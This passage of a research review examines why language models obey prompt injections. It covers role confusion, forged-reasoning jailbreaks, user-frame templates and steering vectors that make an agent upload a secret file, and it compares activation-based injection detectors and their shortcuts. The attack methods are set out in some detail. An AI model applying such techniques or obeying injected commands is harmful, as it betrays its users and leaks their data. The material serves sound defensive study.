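This happened in a conversation in which an assistant talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. By the end, the margin for questions on that topic had turned negative, and the model's accuracy on them had fallen from 77.8 percent to zero. On general science questions, the margin stayed clearly positive and accuracy fell only from 99 to 95 percent. A conversation about whether the model was conscious produced a similar reversal on questions about consciousness.

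A probe trained on plain questions also reversed when the user announced that it was "opposite day", which suggested that it was tracking the expected answer instead of the true one. To guard against this, the researchers included such prompts in the training data for the later probes, but these still reversed. Since general facts stayed on the correct side, the statements relevant to the conversation had moved across the axis, rather than the whole axis flipping.

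Lampinen and colleagues think the model represents what its current role would assert. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written shifted the margin much less than conversations in which it had supposedly taken part. Replaying scripted conversations that the model had not generated itself also shifted the margin.

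The questions in these experiments were identical, so the conversation history clearly had an effect, but that effect could be partly reversed. After the chakra conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the user asked for a review and the assistant criticised its earlier replies. This moved the margin much of the way back, though not to a positive value.

In a separate experiment, the researchers computed a steering vector at the token before the answer to make the model more likely to say yes. It worked when the chakra questions were asked without a preceding conversation. After the chakra conversation, it made the model more likely to say no, but after the conversation about consciousness it kept its usual effect. A defender who tests a vector on short prompts, or even on some long ones, therefore can't be sure which way it will push the model in the next conversation.

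The study covered only a few conversations, and its main measurements came after the model had received an answer, so the study does not show that the reversed scores caused the wrong answers. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. Many of the steering experiments that look most reliable used small models and short prompts, where such a reversal would be least likely to appear.

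## Does injected text work because the model takes it for a trusted speaker?

Ye and colleagues explain why models obey injected commands by what they call role confusion. In their account, a model infers who is speaking mostly from how text sounds and only weakly from its role label, so text that sounds like a trusted role gains that role's authority. Weakened recognition of harm may help some jailbreaks, but it can't be the general reason models obey commands in web pages, because those commands need not look harmful.

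They describe two ways a model could resist a hidden command. It could detect that the command is in a tool's output, where no text has the authority to give orders, and this would work however the command was worded. Or it could recognise a familiar kind of attack, which would work only if the wording was close to what it saw in training. They think current models rely on recognising familiar attacks, which would explain why models with near-perfect scores on fixed tests still fail against people who keep rewording an attack.

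### Reading the role from activations

Testing this requires measuring which role the model assigns to each token. A probe trained on ordinary conversations wouldn't be suitable, because it could score well by detecting style alone. In those conversations, each role label goes with a typical style, since user messages tend to be questions or requests and reasoning is clipped.

Ye and colleagues removed this confound by using identical text for every role. They took 250 passages of non-conversational web text and put each one inside the markers for each of the five roles, which gave about 1,250 sequences per model. They trained a probe at each layer to predict from a token's activation which markers surrounded the passage, leaving out the marker tokens themselves. Since the passages are the same for every role, their topic and style cannot help the probe. They also added random filler so that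 the probe could not use a token's position.

The probe gives each token five probabilities, one for each label, that add up to 1. A token's user-likeness is the probability of the user label, and its reasoning-likeness is the probability of the reasoning label.

In a conversation about gardening, the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b averaged 85 percent reasoning-likeness with the correct labels. It averaged 83 percent with no labels at all, and 85 percent when the whole conversation carried the user label. In that last case its user-likeness was only 2 percent. A larger test used 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output, which is roughly the position of an injected command. These are the average scores of the user messages, in percent:

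| Model | User-likeness, user label | User-likeness, tool label | Tool-likeness, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

Position, like style, can outweigh a label. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the very start of the input scored close to 100 percent as system text, while a correctly labelled system prompt placed 100 tokens in scored about 5 percent.

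### What the label still does

Ye and colleagues go too far in concluding from these results that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. Suppose, for example, that the model represents text with two numbers, and that neutral text is at (2, 0) under the user label and (−2, 0) under the tool label. A probe that has to choose between the two roles learns to use the first number, x. If it gives the user role a probability of σ(x), neutral text scores 0.88 under the user label and 0.12 under the tool label. If writing like a user adds (4, 12), such text under the tool label lands at (2, 12). It scores 0.88, the same as neutral text under the user label, even though the second number differs.

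The label still moves this text by 4, as much as it moves neutral text, but the style outweighs it. The second number, which the probe ignores, also differs between the imitation and neutral text with the user label. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), a longer write-up by the same researchers, makes the more careful claim that labels and style project onto the same linear direction, and that style does so more strongly.

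There is direct evidence that some models represent labels and use them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in an assistant, a user or a system message. In 13 of 25 models, the activations distinguished the assistant version from the other two. Seven models, including gpt-oss-20b, could also report which messages were their own. In six of these models, the researchers replaced the activations' coordinates along eight directions per layer with those from the user version. The models then claimed their own messages at most 7 percent of the time. The reverse edit made them claim some of the user's messages, but the size of this effect varied widely.

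These edits show that a label can control what a model does when nothing contradicts it. Because the text was always the same, they don't show what happens when the label and the style conflict, as they do in a prompt injection. The experiment also didn't include the tool role.

### Forged reasoning

If text gains a role's authority by sounding like that role, imitating the model's own reasoning should work best, since a model normally acts on conclusions it has already reached. Ye and colleagues had another language model write short passages in the target's reasoning style, each concluding that a harmful request was allowed, and added them to the requests. Across 313 requests, six OpenAI models complied 0 to 4 percent of the time when the requests were sent alone or with standard jailbreaks. With the forged passages, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80 percent of the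 time, and the three GPT-5 models 17 to 52 percent.

In the web-page task, adding forged reasoning to the hidden command raised the theft success rate to between 56 and 70 percent on every model tested. Absurd justifications, such as ones that depended on the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well (60 percent) as plausible ones (63 percent).

Style mattered much more. When the researchers had the forged passages reworded in ordinary language, keeping the argument, average success fell from 61 to 10 percent. They also changed one feature of the style at a time:

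| Change to the forged reasoning | Reasoning-likeness (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 61 |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75 | 58 |
| One characteristic two-word phrase replaced | 65 | 42 |
| Five such phrases replaced | 60 | 42 |
| Clipped syntax turned into normal prose | 42 | 26 |
| Everything reworded | 20 | 10 |

The paper labels these as results for gpt-oss-20b, but elsewhere it reports a success rate above 80 percent for that model without rewording. The comparison between rows is therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers.

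Across all 626 attempts, half with the original style and half reworded, success rose from 9 percent in the group with the lowest reasoning-likeness to 90 percent in the highest. Pooling the two halves weakens this as evidence that reasoning-likeness drives the attack. The original forgeries mostly succeed and the reworded ones mostly fail, so anything that differs between the halves, probably including average sentence length, will correlate with success.

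### One command in 212 frames

Ordinary prompt injections imitate the user, and users have no single style that an experimenter could remove. Ye and colleagues therefore kept the wording of one command fixed and varied only the text around it, using 212 templates they wrote. Some explicitly labelled the command as coming from the user, a tool or another source, and others imitated the role markers of other models. Thirty controls contained no sign of a role. In each of 1,000 trials, they placed a random template in one of ten pages, also chosen at random, and asked an agent running gpt-oss-20b to summarise the page.

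They measured user-likeness only on the command's tokens, leaving out the template and the page. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24 percent of the total but all of the top 5 percent by user-likeness. The agent sent the secret file in 2 percent of the trials with the lowest user-likeness and 70 percent of those with the highest.

This result is harder to explain in other ways than the forged-reasoning result, because the command never changed. But it doesn't show that high user-likeness is enough for an attack to succeed. In gpt-oss-120b, ordinary user messages scored 85 percent user-likeness under a tool label, yet the model resisted almost all of the standard injections in the web-page task. The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different texts, but it fits the idea that a model can misidentify the speaker and still recognise a familiar attack.

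### A replication, and a failed control

Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), repeated the core experiments in 2026 on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card. The effects all went in the same direction as in the original experiments, but their sizes differed. For instance, forged reasoning scored about 67 percent reasoning-likeness at the layer Ye and colleagues used, and reached about 87 percent only at an earlier layer.

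Mogford doubted the causal claim. Changing the style changes both the probe's reading and the attack's success, so the reading might only accompany whatever makes the attack work. Mogford therefore kept the text fixed and steered the activations along the probe's reasoning direction. The test used 16 harmful requests, each with a forged passage in its original style and in a reworded version.

At first the result seemed to show that reasoning-likeness indicates whether an attack will succeed but doesn't cause the success. When steering brought both versions to a reasoning-likeness of about 0.93, the reworded attacks still succeeded only 25 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the original ones.

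Mogford then ran a positive control to test whether the method could detect an effect at all. This used a second vector, built from the difference between attacks that had succeeded and attacks the model had refused, which should change compliance if any vector does. Steering the model towards compliance on the reworded attacks changed their success rate from 25 to 19 percent, and steering it towards refusal on the original attacks changed theirs from 75 to 62 percent. With 16 requests, those changes amount to one and two requests. Since even this vector hardly changed compliance, the failure of the probe's direction was not evidence for or against role confusion, and Mogford withdrew the initial conclusion.

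A stronger method is activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Mogford copied the activations of the reworded passage into the run with the original passage, at three layers, and success fell from 75 to 25 percent. But random changes of the same size reduced it just as much. Copying only the part in the probe's role directions had no effect until that part was amplified, and then it reduced success no more than an equally large change in random directions. Apparently, almost any large disturbance to the activations stops the forged passage from working. With only 16 requests, the test could also have missed a moderate difference between the role directions and random ones.

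Mogford mentions two clues that the probe's direction accompanies compliance without causing it. One is that about 95 percent of the difference between original and reworded passages lay outside the role directions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because rewording a passage changes many things unrelated to compliance. The four directions that separate the five roles still held about 5 percent of the difference, far more than the tenth of a percent or so they would hold of a random difference in a space of a few thousand dimensions.

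The other clue is stronger because the probe's score no longer predicted which attacks would succeed once the style was held fixed. If resemblance to reasoning drove success, higher-scoring forgeries in the same style should have succeeded at least somewhat more often, unless their scores were too similar for the difference to show.

### The reply, premise by premise

Charles Ye replied on the discussion site LessWrong, under the name charlescye. He accepted that the probes measure the role but do not find the vector that controls behaviour, and added that the team's early steering results had looked good but turned out not to be robust. The causal claim is about role confusion itself, whichever direction represents it, and rests on an argument that economists use when they cannot set a variable directly.

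Suppose a government offers a training course to people chosen at random, and those who get the offer later earn more. The course must have raised their earnings, provided that the offer affects earnings only by getting people onto the course. In the injection experiment, the template is the offer, role confusion is attendance and obedience is earnings. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The command is fixed and only the template varies.
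2. User-likeness goes together with success, so either role confusion causes success, success causes role confusion, or something else causes both.
3. Success cannot be the cause, because the model generates its reply after the measurement.
4. A common cause would have to vary with the real role labels when the content is fixed, respond to fake declarations, and influence compliance. Anything that meets all three conditions is the role or a component of it.

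The first premise holds because the researchers drew the templates at random, so differences in success between templates come from the templates and not from the pages or the command. The third premise also holds, at least for the reply itself. An earlier layer might already have marked the command as something to act on, but that would be a common cause, which falls under the fourth premise.

The fourth premise has a gap, because the template might be a common cause that raises user-likeness and obedience separately. For example, the model could obey because it attends directly to the words declaring that the command comes from the user, while the change in the command's own activations has no effect. No single internal variable would then need to meet all three conditions. The training example has the same proviso, that the offer must not affect earnings in any other way.

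Ye and colleagues used a regression to predict the log-odds of success from user-likeness and the role that the template declared. For a given declared role, a rise of 10 percentage points in user-likeness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (the coefficient was 6.01). At the same user-likeness, a command declared to be the user's also had about 4.4 times the odds of success of one declared to be tool output. Either the template also affects obedience by some route other than role confusion, or the probe measures role confusion imperfectly and the declared role makes up for some of the error. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations.

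The last step, from "a component of the role" to the role, also assumes a lot. User text in training is mostly things to act on, so a model could represent only "this is an instruction for me" and not who is speaking. That representation would still vary with the user label, respond to a fake declaration and increase compliance. Many people would call it a component of the user role, but finding it would not show that the model mistakes one speaker for another.

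In the same reply, Ye concedes that the argument is weaker for forged reasoning, because rewording a passage changes many things at once.

### Steering a command from tool to user

In July 2026 another team repeated the steering experiment on gpt-oss-20b with the fixed command. They put the command into a Wikipedia page in two frames, one imitating the markers of a user message and the other those of tool output. They then averaged the layer 11 activations of the command's tokens in each frame and subtracted the tool-frame mean from the user-frame mean to get a steering vector.

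They added this vector at layer 11 at a range of strengths, then let the agent carry on with its task. In the tool frame, the agent almost never sent the file without steering. As they increased the strength, the rate at which it carried out the hidden command rose steadily to nearly 80 percent. Steering in the opposite direction cut the rate to nearly 0. They ran 50 trials at each strength, plus 20 with a random vector as a control. With 50 trials, a rate of 80 percent is uncertain by roughly 11 points either way, which is small compared with the change they found.

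The vector came from a different source than Mogford's, which was the probe's own direction. A probe's weights depend on what separates the examples most reliably, which may not be what later layers use. Suppose a user frame shifts activations by (3, 1), but the first number also varies a lot from token to token for other reasons. The best probe may then rely almost entirely on the second number, with weights close to (0, 1). If the model's decision depends on the first number, adding (0, 1) changes only the probe's reading, whereas adding (3, 1) also changes the decision.

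The experiments also used different roles and tasks. Mogford steered towards reasoning to get answers to harmful requests, while the later team steered towards the user to get an agent to run a command. The later team also derived its vector from identical command text in both frames, so differences in wording could not affect it. Any of these differences could explain why one attempt worked and the other didn't.

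The new result closes much of the gap in Ye's argument. The page still contained the fake tool markers when the agent obeyed, so changing the command's activations was enough without the words of a user declaration. The increase is also better evidence than the decrease, because Mogford found that random damage can stop an attack, but damage is unlikely to make an agent find a file and upload it in several correct steps.

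It is still unclear what the user vector represents, because it contains everything that the user frame changed on average, including any general tendency to act on the text. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) gives a reason for caution, because its steering vectors were meant to make models obey the system prompt over the user but reliably changed outputs regardless of role. A useful further test would apply the user vector to a command that a model should ignore for some reason other than its source. The user-vector experiment also used only one pair of frames, one command and one model.

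For declared roles, an injected command behaves much as the steering view predicts. A frame changes the activations of the command's tokens, and adding that change as a constant vector at a single layer can produce the same effect without the frame.

### A different role direction on realistic attacks

A vector that works on one command in one frame may not control injections in general. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a role direction from user messages that contained the same command twice, once as a request to carry out and once as text to summarise. "Role" here means whether a command is an instruction or data in the user's task, not which marker surrounds it. Probes distinguished the two roles with AUROCs of about 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when the researchers trained them on one pairing of role and quotation marks and tested them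 on the reverse.

They then took pairs of requests that needed different tools, a weather service and a calculator, and swapped only the part of the activation along the role direction. At layers 18 to 22 of the Qwen model, this changed the chosen tool in 82 to 98 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 7 percent when they swapped everything else. In earlier layers, where a probe could already read the role, the same swap changed nothing.

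This is weaker evidence that role controls action than it looks, because both requests in each pair were genuine instructions from the user. A direction that carried only role should hardly have differed between them, so it seems to contain other information too, perhaps about which tool to call. Yu and colleagues also point out that the test shows the model is sensitive to an edit, but doesn't show how the unedited model decides.

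Reducing the role direction made little difference to attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents with tools meet injected commands. The attack success rate stayed near its starting value of 34.6 percent on Qwen and fell only from 32.5 to 31.6 percent on Llama. Steering with a direction computed as the difference between runs where the agent obeyed the injection and runs where it resisted lowered the rates to 21.2 and 19.5 percent. The role direction was still a fairly good predictor of whether an attack would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.835 at one layer of Qwen.

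These results don't contradict the steering experiment, because the two vectors came from different contrasts. They do show that reasonable methods won't all find the same "role" direction.

### Is writing style a role signal?

Nobody has yet produced a comparable steering result for forged reasoning. The July team left it out because its method takes the difference between declared roles, whereas in Ye and colleagues' experiments style made text register as reasoning. Subtracting the activations of a reworded passage from those of the original would capture the style, but also every other change the rewording made.

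One of those changes could be how predictable the text is to the model. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 questions. Each model was more certain about what came next when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. In Llama-3.1-70B, the assistant label lowered uncertainty further, but the model's own text lowered it even under the user label or with no label. Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, and changing that signal changed the model's uncertainty.

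A close imitation of a model's reasoning would presumably also be more predictable to the model than a paraphrase in ordinary prose. Rewording could then weaken an attack by making the text less predictable, whether or not the model treats predictable text as its own thoughts. An experimenter could separate these explanations by comparing paraphrases that are equally predictable to the model but resemble its reasoning to different degrees.

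According to Ye and colleagues, the leading closed models now mostly resist the forgery, apparently by detecting that the passage doesn't sound like their own reasoning. This fix worries them because it still relies on style and makes a model less likely to act on its real reasoning. If they are right, a better imitation might work again. The large effect of rewording is still good evidence that style influenced the models they tested, but it remains unclear whether style did so by making the models treat the forged text as their own reasoning.

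## Can activations reveal a prompt injection?

If an injected command shifts a model's activations, a defender could try to measure the shift before the model acts. Ye and colleagues' results suggest this could work, because their role probe's reading of a hidden command correlated with how often the agent obeyed it. Other researchers have built detectors for this purpose, but these read different parts of the model and do not all detect the same thing.

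### Comparing activations before and after

In 2024, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues introduced an early activation-based detector, TaskTracker, which detects what they call task drift. According to *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026), TaskTracker takes the model's activations after it has read some external text and subtracts its activations from before. A logistic regression, a simple probe that outputs a probability, then classifies the difference.

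This difference resembles a prompt effect, with the external text as the added context. Harmless text shifts activations too, so a large shift alone doesn't show an attack. Suppose reading a harmless page shifts the two-number model by (3, 1), and reading the same page with a hidden command shifts it by (3, 4). The page shifts the first number by 3 in both cases, so the probe has to learn to use the second.

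Detecting injections from activations seems to be harder with long texts. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *PIShield* that TaskTracker flagged 86 and 71 percent of the harmless texts in two datasets of long documents, compared with at most 5 percent in four datasets of short ones. They also point out that an injection close to the user's task, such as a command to answer the user's question wrongly, may cause too little drift to detect.

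PIShield, a detector by Zou and colleagues, checks only whether the external text contains an instruction, regardless of the user's task. The defender runs that text alone through a model and applies a logistic regression to the last token's activation at one layer. Zou and colleagues trained the regression on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an inserted instruction, and chose the layer that classified held-out examples best. On average, PIShield flagged 0.5 percent of harmless texts and missed 1.4 percent of attacks. It can also flag a document that legitimately contains instructions, such as a recipe or an email asking a colleague to bring a laptop, because it can't distinguish instructions meant for the model from those meant for a person.

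### Where the model is looking

Attention Tracker, which Hung and colleagues published in 2025, reads attention weights. When a model is about to reply, each attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens. If a head gives a share A(I) to the user's instruction and a share A(D) to the data, its focus score is

focus = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

A head that gives 0.3 of its attention to the instruction and 0.1 to the data has a focus of 0.75. If a command in the data reverses those shares, the focus drops to 0.25. The method chooses heads by comparing their focus on ordinary prompts with their focus on a small set of artificial attacks. It keeps a head only if its average focus drops under attack by more than four times the sum of the standard deviations for the two sets. It then averages the focus of the chosen heads and flags inputs where the average is low.

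Kawasaki and Lee (Kawasaki works at HiddenLayer, a security company) tested the method on five models. It had an average AUROC of 0.97 on attacks in single messages but only 0.57 on the AgentDojo benchmark. The 0.57 is uncertain because the test had just 51 samples, but the focus scores of attacked and harmless inputs overlapped heavily. One reason may be that AgentDojo's tool outputs are long, and a long document can draw attention away from the instruction simply because it contains more tokens.

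The heads also behaved differently there. In the smallest model, about 42 percent of heads gave relatively more attention to the user's instruction when there was an injection. Attention Tracker discards these heads because it keeps only those whose attention to the instruction drops. Kawasaki and Lee replaced the plain average with a learned positive or negative weight for each head. This version scored 0.94 on new AgentDojo samples when trained on AgentDojo, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on other data. The attention weights did contain a signal, but finding it required training examples from the same kind of agent.

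### Steering vectors as detectors

A steering vector can also serve as a detector. In this role the defender doesn't add it to anything, but measures how far an activation extends along it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, did this for agents with a narrow purpose, such as a recipe assistant. They subtracted the average activation for permitted requests ("How to make a cake") from the average for off-topic ones ("Provide one reason why people should recycle"), using as few as 30 pairs. The result is an ordinary difference-in-means vector *v*, and the score of a new request with activation *h* is

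score = h·v / ‖v‖

When users wrapped off-topic requests in injection phrases, the score fell, but in later layers it stayed well above that of permitted requests. Wang and colleagues report that the detector missed fewer than 1 percent of attacks, but these were direct injections, in which the user's request was itself forbidden. This vector would detect little in a hidden command that asks for something the agent is allowed to do.

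Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, look for instructions in external text instead, and adjust the difference in means for noise. Their detector, AEGIS, uses the direction

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is the average activation for instructions, μ₂ the average for ordinary text, and Σ describes how much the activations for instructions vary. If the dimensions vary independently, this divides each difference by its variance. With a difference of (3, 1) and variances of 9 and 1, the weights become (0.33, 1), so the detector relies mostly on the second number, where the difference is smaller but more consistent.

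AEGIS also lets several layers vote. If each of *L* layers raises a false alarm with probability *β*, and the detector flags a text only when at least a share *q* of them agree, the probability of a false alarm is at most

exp(−2L(q − β)²)

With β = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the bound is about 0.04 for ten layers and 0.002 for 20. It assumes that the layers make independent errors, which is doubtful. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a harmless text that looks like an instruction at one layer will often look like one at the next.

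### Probes inside an agent

An agent reads many tool outputs during one task, so its operator needs a warning at the turn when an injection arrives. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on AgentDojo conversations to provide this warning. At each turn, the probe reads one activation just before the agent replies. It should output "exposed" if the latest tool output contains an injection, whether or not the agent obeys it.

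The researchers tested eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on combinations of applications, attack wordings and system prompts that were all absent from the training data. AUROCs ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers reported the result from whichever layer did best on that same test.

A probe on the small Qwen3-8B also detected injections in other models' conversations about as well as those models' own probes did. An operator could therefore use a small open model to monitor a closed one. The probe can work without any information about the model under attack because a second model can detect exposure to an injection by reading the conversation. Whether an agent will obey the injection, however, depends on the agent.

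### Present, recognised, obeyed

An injection can be present in a text without the model recognising it, and the model can recognise it and still obey. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the exposure probe had flagged it. They had GPT-5.4 judge the model's written reasoning and its next action:

| What the model did | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
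| Recognised the risk but took a non-defensive action | 298 | 47.0% |
| Never mentioned the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Recognised the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

The probe was right in every turn, but the model acted defensively in fewer than a quarter of them. These turns came from two of the hardest attack settings, so the proportions would probably differ in other settings. Non-defensive actions also include steps that only prepared for the attacker's task, so a non-defensive action doesn't necessarily mean the attack succeeded.

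The model also did not need to recognise an attack to stay safe. When it reasoned defensively and acted safely in a turn, the attack eventually failed 92.9 percent of the time. But such turns made up only 47.8 percent of the turns in conversations where the attack failed. The other turns showed no visible defence, perhaps because the model carried on with the user's task.

Predicting from activations whether the model will obey an injection is harder than detecting that it has been exposed to one. On Qwen3-8B, probes trained to predict whether an attack would succeed had AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for probes trained on exposure. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because the outcome can depend on later turns and on random choices in generating the reply, which happen after the probe is applied.

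An exposure probe can still help by triggering a defense. Whenever the probe fired, Dong and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a few sentences saying that it had just seen untrusted content and must not carry out tasks from it. This reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 47.2 to 2.9 percent. Adding the sentences at every turn worked about as well (3.6 percent), but the model completed only 54.3 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 69.1 percent when the probe triggered them. The added text provided the protection, and the probe kept it out of most harmless turns.

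### Catching attacks that would have failed

Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security vendor Operant AI, tested whether detectors do better on successful or failed attacks. They compared five methods on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless controls. Every prompt had the same layout, a trusted task followed by external content. Another language model judged each reply twice, and doubtful cases were reviewed further. An attack counted as successful only if the reply clearly did what the attacker wanted. By that standard, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

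Besides PIShield, Attention Tracker and the exposure probe, they adapted Ye and colleagues' role probe to measure how much the external content resembled system text. The fifth method was Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words that the model might be about to use. A probe then looked for words such as "injection" and "fraud". These are the AUROCs against the same harmless controls:

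| Detector | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

An overall score doesn't show this pattern. On all 2,000 Qwen attacks together, Attention Tracker scored 0.794 and PIShield 0.793. The overall AUROC averages the scores for successful and failed attacks, weighted by the number of each. For PIShield, it is 0.4 × 0.637 + 0.6 × 0.898.

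The share of attacks that succeed can therefore determine which detector scores higher. If only 5 percent of the attacks had succeeded and the scores within each group had stayed the same, PIShield's overall score would have risen to 0.885 and Attention Tracker's would have fallen to 0.704, even though PIShield would still have been worse at catching successful attacks. The better a model resists injections, the more a detector's score on a benchmark of attacks against that model depends on catching attempts that would have failed anyway.

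Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for both the detector and the model to recognise, so the attacks PIShield ranks highest tend to be ones the model rejects. Attention Tracker measures how much the model draws on the external content as it begins its reply, which is closer to what makes an attack succeed.

The wording of the attacks may explain part of the difference. To get more successes, the researchers took failed attacks, added a sentence telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as "the controlling request", and kept only the versions that then succeeded. These versions make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma and none of the failed ones, so a detector that responds to the added sentence would appear good at detecting success. On Qwen they make up only 53 of the 800 successful attacks, and the same split between detectors appeared, so the added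 sentence can't be the whole explanation.

PIShield was also at a disadvantage. Gupta and Tembey retrained it on 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts, far fewer than the original 20,000 examples. They also applied it to the full prompt, which always contained one genuine instruction, the user's task. Probes on activations seem to need a lot of data. The exposure probe on Qwen3-8B reached 0.909 with 256 training examples and 0.976 with the full set. Kawasaki and Lee trained logistic regressions on activations from four fairly small datasets, and the regressions averaged only 0.58 on datasets they had not been trained on. But a shortage of data doesn't explain why the retrained PIShield scored as high as 0.980 on failed attacks.

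Attention Tracker's results here were excellent, but it scored near chance on AgentDojo. Gupta and Tembey's prompts were single messages with a clearly marked boundary between task and content, which is much closer than AgentDojo to the setting the method was designed for.

### Predicting whether the model will obey

A detector that blocks every injection also blocks work that the model would have done correctly. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the share of attacks the model would have resisted that the defence blocks anyway. If an agent would obey 10 of 100 injections, blocking all 100 stops those 10 but also interrupts the 90 tasks that the agent would have completed safely, so the share is 100 percent.

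BASIS uses two probes and blocks an input only if both fire. One detects whether an injection is present, and the other predicts whether the model will follow it. Both use the same focus score as Attention Tracker, but they take it from every head in the model, and training sets the weights of most heads to zero. If the second probe flagged 9 of the 10 dangerous injections and 9 of the 90 others, one attack would get through, and the share of the others blocked would drop to 10 percent.

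Detecting an injection is different from predicting whether it will succeed. Gupta and Tembey report that the BASIS presence probe detected injections perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 across six models, but scored only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed. The probe trained on obedience averaged 0.953 at predicting success. That is better than Dong and colleagues' success probes did, but the two teams used different tasks, and only Dong and colleagues worked with long agent conversations.

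Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the agent can do. Finishing 81 more tasks might justify one bad summary from a summariser, but probably not one successful attack on an agent with access to a bank account. The obedience probe also needs examples of the particular model following injected instructions, so an operator would presumably have to collect new ones whenever the model changed.

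### Recognising the dataset

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and that may have little to do with attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) of Zenity, another security vendor, trained probes on 18 datasets of jailbreaks, harmful requests, injections and ordinary text. When samples from every dataset appeared in both the training and the test data, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time and tested on the omitted one, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

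Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe could classify their text correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same activations with 89.1 percent accuracy. Results on individual datasets also varied widely between models. The probe on Llama detected 98.9 percent of the attacks in InjecAgent, which target agents with tools, while the probe on the small Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

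Part of the drop may come from new kinds of attack in the held-out dataset, which would make the task harder even for a probe that used no shortcuts. Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the whole gap. Removing 14 interpretable features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information.

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some samples more weight. They changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, and none came close to closing the gap. The worst remedy, removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Those directions evidently also contained information about attacks, which was lost when they were removed.

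### Recognising the moment

The exposure probes did well on unfamiliar applications and attacks, but Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a shortcut of this kind that such a test can't reveal. In the standard evaluation, the harmless examples are other turns from the same attacked conversations, before or after the injection arrives. Exposed turns therefore tend to come at particular points in a conversation and to follow longer tool outputs.

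To test how well position and length could reveal an injection, they trained a classifier on seven numbers describing only those features, with no access to the model or the words. It had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the activation probes. Dong and colleagues had checked for shortcuts by comparing scores on training and held-out data, and the gap narrowed as they added data. But this check can't detect a shortcut that works equally well on both.

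Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with three kinds of harmless cases at the same point in the same task. A clean twin is the same turn without the injection, a look-alike keeps the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice, and the third kind is an instruction meant for a human reader, such as the request to bring a laptop. Standard probes flagged most examples of all three kinds. They still detected something about the injection itself, since they ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications.

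The proposed fix is to add clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as harmless examples, along with some attacks in plain text without the usual formatting. These are the median shares flagged at the default threshold across six models, in percent. "Matched" means trained with the additions:

| Case | Familiar applications, standard | Familiar applications, matched | New applications, standard | New applications, matched |
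|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Look-alike | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Instruction to a human | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Plain-text attack | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

In familiar applications, false alarms fall sharply and the probe still detects almost as many attacks. In new applications, false alarms fall further, but the probe misses many more plain-text attacks.

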